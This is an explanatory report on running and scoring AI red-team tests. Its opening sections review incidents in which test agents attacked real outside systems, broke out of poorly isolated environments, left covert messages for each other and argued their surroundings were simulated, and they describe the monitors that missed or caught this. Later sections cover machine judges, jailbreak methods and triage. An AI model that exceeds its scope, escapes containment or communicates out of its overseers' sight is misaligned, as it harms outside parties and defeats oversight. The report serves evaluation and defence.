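None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases stated which systems belonged to the exercise. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

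A clearer instruction might have helped. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and when researchers edited its record to make it clearer that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

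In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI case in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A sentence about scope takes little effort to add and reduces the risk with some models, but the test's safety cannot depend on a model obeying it.

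Impossible tasks seem to have made things worse at OpenAI as well. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI now trains models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route leads to a solution. To see what a model does when it is stuck, Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope.

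### Isolation

The three organisations had different reasons for a connection to the internet, and so needed different remedies.

Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet access and told the model so in its prompts, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had left them connected. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped. The false statement in the prompts may also have done harm, because it gave the model a reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

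OpenAI had tried to cut its isolated machines off from the internet, but they could still install software through a shared internal service that was connected to it. The agents found flaws in that service that nobody knew about, so a checklist would not have been enough. OpenAI has built stronger barriers between risky workloads and the internet. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments and tests in which the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. Those agents tried to escape from hardened virtual machines, find new paths to the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

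AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download the tools a human attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time. People had weighed the risk for earlier models and accepted it, and AISI concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires an active justification for internet access. By 1 October, AISI had tightened network controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

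In the AISI case, somebody had authorised the access, which suggests that human approval alone does not make tests safe. An authorisation needs an expiry date, or at least a rule that a more capable model requires new approval.

The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. There are good reasons to test without such protections, but then the same person should decide whether to remove them and whether to allow a connection, because that person can see that doing both is much riskier than doing either alone.

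### Watching while the test runs

No live monitoring caught Anthropic's cases. Anthropic began looking in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found incidents dating back to January. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

AISI was quicker to stop its agents' unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself, and one might have flagged or blocked the behaviour days earlier.

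At OpenAI, people saw the warning signs but did not connect them. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. When the shared service failed in early July, the security team blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that response did not understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

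OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing with tools once a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

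Monitoring a model's written reasoning is not fully reliable. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own cases, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that assessed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that account and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

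### What a person reading the prompts could have caught

In these tests, a few written instructions started many hours of work, so a person could have read every instruction carefully, unlike in a run with 100,000 attacks. The table separates the faults that such a reader could have found from those that needed a different check.

| Fault | Visible in the prompt? | A check that could have caught it |
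|---|---|---|
| No statement of which systems were in scope (Anthropic) | Yes | Reading the prompt |
| Fictional company shared a real company's name (Anthropic) | Yes, to someone who looked it up | Searching for every name in the scenario |
| Prompt implied that no permitted solution existed (AISI) | Probably, to someone who knew the solution | Solving the task from the prompt alone |
| Machines were online despite the prompt (Anthropic) | No | Testing the connection before the run |
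| Shared service offered a route out (OpenAI) | No | Attacking the containment first |
| Open internet access rested on an old judgment (AISI) | No | Renewing the permission for each new model |
| Tests restarted before anyone understood the warning signs (OpenAI) | No | Giving one person the evidence and the power to refuse |
| Agents kept acting out of scope | No | Live monitoring that can stop a run |

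Prompt approval could have found some real faults at Anthropic and AISI for very little money. It might have prevented some of the Opus 4.7 runs, given how that model responded to clues about authorisation. It would have done little in the OpenAI case, where the prompts were not the problem, and perhaps little in the Mythos 5 case. A reviewer would have had to test the connection to discover that the sentence "you have no internet access" was false.

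The shop can easily arrange most of this before any attacks begin. If its assistant can place orders and write to sellers, whoever authorises the test should try both from the test account and confirm that no real seller receives anything. They should also know how to stop the run and who will be watching it overnight.

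## Scoring outputs: how machine judges and people disagree

Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that a herbal capsule "supports healthy blood sugar". A pharmacist may score this as a medical claim, while a colleague in marketing may see only standard packet wording. An automated pipeline needs a single score, usually from a judge model. Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with people's, so it helps to know first how well people agree with each other.

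### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two people, like that between a judge and a person, looks high when failures are rare, even if the two never flag the same reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of outputs on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of "failure" scores at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

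Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 replies and each flags 60 as failures, but only 10 replies appear on both lists. Each has flagged 50 replies that the other passed, and both have passed 890, so they agree on 900 replies, or 90 percent. Chance alone would give an agreement rate of 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. When one reviewer flags a reply, the other agrees only one time in six. If each had flagged half of the replies, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

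*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of safeguards around open-weight models. Two judges agreed on 92.5 percent of 120 replies from a Llama 2 model, but their kappa was only 0.43 because both scored nearly every reply as a harmless refusal.

In a sample with few failures, the verdicts on two or three replies can change kappa a lot. Kappa also doesn't show which rater is right, or whether the errors are misses or false alarms, so a study should report the four counts used to calculate it as well.

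Two studies with trained raters found similar agreement between people. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 between two doctoral students in cybersecurity who judged whether a conversation broke the rules. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) reports 0.69 between two safety experts. A machine judge with a kappa of 0.7 against a person would therefore agree with that person about as well as a second person does. People also disagree with themselves. One of the two researchers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study relabelled 124 replies after an interval and gave the same label to 93 percent of them, a kappa of 0.80.

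### Why raters differ

Some disagreement is plain error. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per item. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, including some who finished suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. Speed is fairly good evidence of carelessness, but identical labels are weaker evidence because a very strict or tolerant person might give them sincerely.

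Unclear rules also cause careful raters to disagree. Rahman and colleagues asked their students to separate violations from severe violations, but found the boundary so subjective that they merged the two categories before measuring agreement. A more precise rule can reduce this disagreement. If the shop decides that "supports healthy blood sugar" counts as a medical claim, the pharmacist and the marketer can both apply the rule, even if one dislikes it.

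Raters with different backgrounds and values can still disagree when the rules are clear. Aroyo and colleagues studied this with a pool of raters balanced by age and ethnicity, and found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a measure that corrects for chance, while white raters had the highest on two measures of how far a group converges on one answer. These results don't show which group finds more conversations unsafe.

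A majority vote hides this disagreement. Among the 104 remaining raters, a vote of 53 to 51 produces the same label as a vote of 104 to 0. If all 23 Black raters had marked a conversation unsafe and everyone else had marked it safe, the majority label would be "safe", by 81 to 23, and would not show who had objected. A panel of three drawn at random from the same pool would reverse that label about one time in eight, so with panels of the usual size the recorded result depends partly on chance.

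For STAR, Weidinger and colleagues chose raters with relevant expertise or background. Medical professionals scored dialogues about medical rules, and fact-checkers scored those about public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group scored the dialogue, as did people outside it for comparison. The researchers report that matching raters to the targeted group produced more sensitive ratings.

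Higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The extra flags could be insults that outsiders miss, or remarks that most people in any group would accept. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people know the stereotypes about their own group better, which researchers can test. They also argue that the people a remark targets have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive. Agreement statistics cannot settle that second argument, because it is about whose judgment should count. Weidinger and colleagues kept every rating, including the arbitrator's, so later readers can see the disagreement.

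### Four judges close to chance

The bleakest results about machine judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and tried them on four open-weight targets with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- **Direct prompting** sends the plain request and samples several replies.
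- **GCG** adds a string of text to the request and adjusts it until the target is likely to begin by agreeing.
- **GCG-REINFORCE** does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- **PAIR** has an attacker model rewrite the request after each failure.
- **Best-of-N** makes random changes to the characters and samples up to 10,000 replies per request.

An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened all the outputs, and people labelled only those it had flagged. They scored each one from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 (partial help with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. The hired labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers checked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

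The paper has some errors in its counts. It gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second is right, since the team labelled 2,370 outputs and the hired labellers 4,272. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, although 1,437 is 22 percent of 6,642. The percentages must be swapped, because the number of outputs reportedly falls with each step from 1 to 5. The two harmless levels must then contain at least two fifths of the outputs, not 22 percent. StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled outputs was therefore only 22 percent, though the paper calls the mix "relatively balanced".

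The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 outputs. For each pairing of attack and target, half the outputs were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Accuracy varied with the pairing. On replies to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model.

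A different cutoff would not have made the judges reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, where 50 percent is chance. Averaging the scores of several judges didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings either.

To correct published success rates, the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. If an attack has a reported rate of 80 percent and only a quarter of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 20 percent. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected one. The correction is rough because it ignores failures the judge missed, and better statistical methods exist. It can also understate an attack's success when several replies to the same request are flagged, because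 only one needs to be harmful. At a precision of 22 percent, one flagged reply gives a 22 percent chance of a real failure, while five independent ones give 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71 percent. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. However, replies to the same request probably share any feature that causes the judge to flag them wrongly, so the chance from five flagged replies is probably below 71 percent.

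Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When every other judge had mislabelled a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent, which would not happen if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. But a 5 percent error rate would make only about 137 of the 2,746 human labels wrong, and at most one judge matched the human label on 971 replies.

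The researchers also offer ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests that judges scored most accurately, on which average accuracy rises to 70 percent. It would give steadier results, but it leaves out the harms that judges find hard to recognise. These may include subtle propaganda, which an attacker has no reason to avoid.

### How an attack collects false positives

When an attack gets many tries, a judge's false flags can give it a high success rate even if the target never produces a harmful reply. At Llama Guard 3's false-flag rate of about 2 percent in Wan and colleagues' study, 100 tries would produce at least one false success 87 percent of the time. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time over the 10,000 tries that Best-of-N allows. These figures assume independent errors, whereas in practice some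 requests would draw many false flags and others none.

Best-of-N makes this worse because it keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. Picking the highest of thousands of noisy scores will sometimes select one with a large error.

GCG-REINFORCE exploits the judge more directly, though its designers did not intend this. Because it searches for higher scores, it can drift towards harmless replies that the judge mislabels as harmful, as Casper and colleagues' attacker did. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, JailJudge ranked replies from GCG-REINFORCE least accurately and those from ordinary GCG most accurately, as one would expect if the attack exploits judges' errors. But this comparison covers only one judge and one target.

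The paper's other evidence for exploitation is weaker. Human-rated harmfulness did not rise as the attacks went on, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so it is unclear whether the attacks were getting better at fooling judges. The researchers had also used StrongREJECT to filter out the early refusals, which they acknowledge may hide real progress from refusing to complying. They also treat PAIR as an attack that ignores judges, although they describe it as refining prompts with a judge's feedback.

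A developer can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the search and another to score the final outputs, provided the two don't make the same errors.

### What the coin-flip result covers

Researchers have reported that machine judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial safety evaluations. This is true of the outputs they tested, but the way they selected those outputs made the task unusually hard. Most attacks fail, often with an obvious refusal that any judge can score. Suppose a run produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are refusals that the judge scores correctly. If it is right on only 55 percent of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 95.5 percent. The near-chance result and the high agreement that developers report for their judges can therefore both be correct.

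Llama Guard 3's results show how much the sample can matter. On the unfiltered replies in Wan and colleagues' study, it caught nearly all the failures and raised few false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it is one of the four judges that performed near chance. The two studies also used different targets and attacks, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

The difficult outputs still matter because they determine the success rate. A judge that classifies every refusal correctly but does no better than chance on the rest is of little use for comparing two attacks. Because of the filter, nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, so the study cannot show how many real failures StrongREJECT missed.

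Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies was a fair way to test whether judges can tell them apart, but a developer cannot expect the same precision in practice, because harmful replies usually make up less than half of real outputs.

The strongest reason not to extend the result to every judge is the choice of judges tested. All four are specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2. The researchers tested no proprietary model as a judge, partly because sending harmful material for scoring often led to account suspensions. Current frontier models are far more capable, but they may not apply a developer's definition of harm, so this needs to be checked.

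A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the labelling rule. The labellers counted any attempt by the target to comply as harmful, even malicious code that could never run. A judge that looks for usable instructions would call such code harmless and be marked wrong. But this rule cannot explain StrongREJECT's many false positives. If the labellers had also required the content to be useful, they would have labelled even fewer replies harmful, and StrongREJECT's precision would have fallen below 22 percent.

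### Judges that miss failures

Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a judge score about 8,000 replies, using a scoring guide from StrongREJECT's developers. One of the two researchers then labelled 618 of the replies without seeing the scores. They deliberately made most of the sample difficult by including 341 replies on which five repeated judgments had split and 197 that the judge had refused to score, for which they used a second judge. They chose the other 80 at random from the replies on which all five judgments agreed.

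The person found 494 failures and the judges found 402, with 342 in common. Measured against the person's labels, the judges had a precision of 85 percent and a recall of 69 percent, so they undercounted the target's failures on this sample.

The precision is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy because 80 percent of the sample were failures, so flagging replies at random would have reached 80 percent precision. The judges also flagged 60 of the 124 harmless replies, or 48 percent. They were therefore not much better at separating harmful from harmless replies than the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although their errors were mostly in the opposite direction. On the 80 replies where the repeated judgments were unanimous, the person agreed 79 percent of the time.

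Said and Sani found a much better judge. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with harmful requests in English and Hausa, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 1,440 replies. On 270 of them, its precision against human labels was 94.4 percent. It missed 26 violations, or 13 percent of the about 195 implied by the published figures. The paper says it missed about one in ten, but that figure, 9.6 percent, is a share of all 270 replies, including those without violations.

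The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Several entries are derived from the counts and percentages in the papers.

| Judge and study | Real failures in the sample | Precision | Recall | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 5% | 69% | 94% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 22% | 22% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Said and Sani) | 72% | 94% | 87% | 13% |
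| Two judges combined (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | 80% | 85% | 69% | 48% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest precision because its sample contained far more failures, but it wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless outputs than Llama Guard 3 did. On this material, it agreed with the human labels about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.69 in both cases. A second check suggested that it might score models from its own family more leniently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as safe, while GPT-4o scored 18 percent of them as safe, and the two judges gave Claude the same rate. But with 150 replies spread over three targets, the difference is probably only about four replies.

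Smaller validation tests also produced mixed results. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) compared two judges with human labels on 400 replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 92.5 percent of replies, and a Qwen model agreed on 95.5 percent. GPT-4.1 missed four times as many failures as the Qwen model, often misinformation in persuasive language. On the 279 conversations that Rahman and colleagues labelled, three judges scored 86, 66 and 62 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Without this test, the researchers could easily have picked one of the weaker two. Their validation still doesn't quite match how they used the judge, because they merged mild and severe violations in the test but counted only severe ones in the attack success rate.

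Similar totals are not enough to validate a machine judge, because the judge and the human raters could have flagged largely different replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-4o score 300 replies in ten languages. The people called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o 150. The researchers describe this 4.6 percent discrepancy as high agreement, but the totals show only that the two disagreed on at least 14 replies.

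Some judges also give unstable scores, or none at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent pairs of identical requests to the same judge with its randomness setting at zero, and 4.7 percent of the pairs got different verdicts. The judge refused to score 240 replies, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those replies as harmless would have lowered the reported attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. A pipeline should record "no verdict" as a separate result and send the reply to another judge or a person.

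### One set of attacks, several verdicts

Changing the judge can change which target looks safest. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks and scores five targets with several judges. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try according to two of the newer judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Target | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
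|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 59% |

The gap is about 30 percentage points for the first two targets. Qwen3 8B is the most vulnerable of the five according to one judge and the least vulnerable according to the other. A developer choosing between these models would draw opposite conclusions about Qwen3 8B from the same attacks, depending on which judge scored them.

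Song and colleagues compared two other judges with people, and agreement again depended on the target. A small GPT model agreed with the human labels on 91 percent of replies from GPT-4.1 mini but on only 13 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1 7B. All of its disagreements on DeepSeek were failures that it passed. The gap is so large that the judge and the people were probably applying different rules. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77 percent of the DeepSeek replies, but it flagged 60 percent of the harmless ones. Its kappa was just 0.15 because nearly all the replies were failures, so a judge that flagged almost everything would usually agree with people by chance.

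Agreement also varies with the type of harm. On DeepSeek's replies, Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge agreed 91 percent of the time about financial theft and 22 percent of the time about unlicensed legal advice.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with six general-purpose models as judges. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to more than two raters. For English replies about violence and similar harms, pairs of judges agreed on safety 92 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance, they agreed 74 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04, which means agreement was slightly worse than chance.

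Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether a language model should give advice in regulated fields at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored most of the advice as unsafe on the ground that it should not, while the other judges mostly accepted the advice. Nobody had told the judges which view to take. The shop's supplement test raises the same question, so the shop should answer it in the judge's instructions before comparing any scores.

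Language has a smaller but noticeable effect. For the violence replies, alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Individual judges also changed their verdicts on the same reply when the researchers translated it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked one too. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which verdicts were right. Machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some replies.

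### When a judge can stand in for a person

A machine judge can reasonably take over the scoring if it agrees with qualified people about as well as they agree with each other, on outputs involving the same kind of target, attack, harm and language as those it will score. Said and Sani's judge roughly meets this standard for their material, but it would need a new check before being used on the shop's product advice.

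A weaker judge may be good enough to detect a large difference. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time against the undefended model and 3 percent of the time with the best safeguard in place. When the researchers replaced the judges' scores with human labels wherever they had them, the success rates rose by at most 6 percentage points. That is far too little to change the main result, but it could reverse the ranking of safeguards whose success rates differ by only a few points.

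A person should check the reported successes when an attack involves thousands of attempts or is refined using the judge's scores, because both select for outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes. A person should also read the conversation behind any finding with serious consequences, such as the shop's AI assistant telling a customer to stop taking her tablets, however accurate the judge is on average.

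When informed people disagree about values, a machine judge can only apply the view in its instructions or the one it learned in training. The organization running the tests has to decide whose view counts, and it should keep the dissenting scores so that it can revisit the decision.

The shop could probably let a judge score replies for invented battery lives, since the product specification shows whether a claim is true. For supplements, it should have two pharmacists score the same sample separately, measure their agreement, and then compare the judge with both. The sample needs to include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because pharmacists who read only flagged replies can measure the judge's precision but not how many medical claims it missed.

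## Triage: deciding which machine findings a person sees

Even an automated judge that agrees well with the shop's pharmacists may flag more conversations than anyone can read carefully. Triage means choosing which ones people will read so they can fix the problems, and accepting that the rest will go unread.

### From a flag to a fix

Somebody has to **confirm** each finding by reading the conversation and deciding whether it breaks the shop's rule. One reading is not always enough. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared automated scoring with human labels on 600 attempted jailbreaks of models from four companies. People then reviewed the 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. They agreed with the original human label in 66 cases and with the automated score in 18. Nobody rechecked the replies where the label and the score had matched,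 so any errors common to both remained.

To **reproduce** a finding, the team sends the same messages to the same version of the assistant several times and counts the failures. A rare failure can still deserve a fix. If the assistant tells one customer in 10,000 to stop taking her tablets, it will do so about 100 times in a million conversations.

Machines can do most of this repetition. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques in three rounds. In a given subject area, a combination had to succeed on at least four of eight harmful requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75 percent of all 72. Short early rounds save money but can discard real findings. An attack that works on 75 percent of requests would fail the first round about 3 percent of the time with a perfect judge, but about one time in five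 with a judge that misses 24 percent of successes, as theirs did on the labelled sample.

Next, the team should merge duplicate findings so that each weakness leads to one repair. It should group them by cause, because two similar medical claims can have different causes. The assistant may have copied one from a seller's listing and invented the other.

The team then has to **rank** the groups by severity, using the order the shop set with its objective, and **route** each group to someone who can fix it. The staff who check sellers' listings can remove a false claim, but only the people who control the assistant's instructions or training can stop it inventing one. They need the rule that the reply broke and a record complete enough to replay the failure.

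### How many flags are real

Suppose a team runs 100,000 attempts, of which 500 are real failures. The judge catches 90 percent of the real failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless replies.

| | Real failures | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Passed | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |

Only 18 percent of the flagged replies are real failures. At three minutes each, reading all 2,440 takes 122 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work.

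The other 50 failures lie among 97,560 passed replies. Checking a random 1,000 of these takes another 50 hours and finds no failures about 60 percent of the time. At the 95 percent confidence level, finding none is compatible with as many as about 290 missed failures, which would put the judge's recall at only 61 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50, reviewers would have to read about 5,700 passed replies, which would take more than twice as long as reading every flagged reply.

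These error rates are not pessimistic, since Timm and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent and a false-negative rate of 23.6 percent. In the shop's run, a judge with those rates would find 382 of the 500 failures, and 14 percent of its flags would be real failures. The miss rate in a full run could be higher, because the labelled sample gave too little weight to failures among passed replies. Two thirds of the sample was split evenly between flagged and passed replies, whereas most replies in a typical run pass.

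### Choosing what people read

The table compares four ways to spend reviewers' time on the shop's run, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. The third row assumes a second judge with the same error rates as the first.

| What people read | Replies | Hours | Real failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 2,440 | 122 | 450 |
| The 500 highest scores | 500 | 25 | About 92 to 450 |
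| Replies on which two judges disagree | 2,430 to 3,990 | 122 to 200 | 55 to 90 |
| A random 1,000 passes | 1,000 | 50 | Usually 0 or 1 |

The number of real failures a person finds by reading the top-scored replies depends on how well the scores rank real failures above false alarms. If the scores carry no information beyond the flag itself, the top 500 will contain about 92 real failures, the same proportion as the rest of the list. The proportion can be even lower if the attack was refined using the judge's scores.

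Disagreement between judges can reveal failures that the main judge passed. Suppose the main judge misses 50 failures and a second judge catches 90% of failures. If their errors are independent, the second judge will flag about 45 of those 50. But judges often make the same mistakes, in which case it will flag fewer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, so a team that reviewed only disagreements would have missed the 9 percent of unanimous answers that were wrong.

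Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two models in a panel of nine. At that correlation, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), where *k* is the number of judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Scoring harm is a different task, so its correlation may be higher or lower.

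To see what such a correlation would do to the shop's run, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two judges' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of replies that both get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity to find how often two safeguards let through the same attack, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no detectors. The next table applies it separately to the real failures and the harmless replies.

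| Verdicts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 445 replies, 405 real failures | 1,225 replies, 423 real failures |
| One flags | 3,990 replies, 90 real failures | 2,430 replies, 55 real failures |
| Both pass | 95,565 replies, 5 real failures | 96,345 replies, 23 real failures |

If the two judges' errors were independent, 91 percent of the flags they both raise would be real, and the shop could almost accept those flags unread. With the correlation, only 35 percent are real, and the number of failures both judges miss rises from 5 to 23. Reading only the disagreements would take about as long as reading all of the first judge's flags but would find 55 failures instead of 450.

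Confidence does not reliably expose errors that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 mistakes that one judge made with high confidence. Three language models judged the same items, and 218 of their 252 verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 121 expected. The written criterion may have clearly pointed to one answer while the human label gave another. In that case, the testing team should rewrite the criterion, because another judge reading it would probably make the same mistake.

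Checking against outside evidence may help more than getting another opinion. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking factual claims against sources when judges agree to accept them but the risk of a shared error is high. For the shop's battery-life claims, the source is the product specification.

Another option is to have people review mainly the replies near the cutoff, where a small change in score reverses the verdict. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), one person labelled a sample of 250 replies that included extra ones from the score bands on either side of the cutoff. The person and the judge agreed on 80 percent of the sample. With each band weighted by its true size, the paper reports that human labels would move the attack success rates by at most about 7 percentage points and would not change its main conclusions. This is an efficient way to check a comparison,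 but it catches few of the judge's confident mistakes, which have scores far from the cutoff.

The shop needs at least two of these methods, because reading flagged replies finds failures to fix, and sampling passed replies measures what the judge misses. If it has only 60 hours for review, it could read every flag that mentions stopping a medicine, a random sample of the other flags, and several hundred passed replies, chosen mostly from conversations about prescription drugs. It should record how it chose each group so that it can weight the results when estimating the total number of failures.

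### Escalating by confidence

A more formal method lets the judge decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. The judges in that paper compared two answers and predicted which one most people would prefer.

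If λ is the threshold and α the tolerated rate of disagreement, the aim is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The researchers used about 500 human-labeled comparisons to set the threshold λ. They started with a very high value, counted how often the judge disagreed with people on comparisons above it, and calculated an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They then lowered the threshold step by step and kept the last value before the bound exceeded α.

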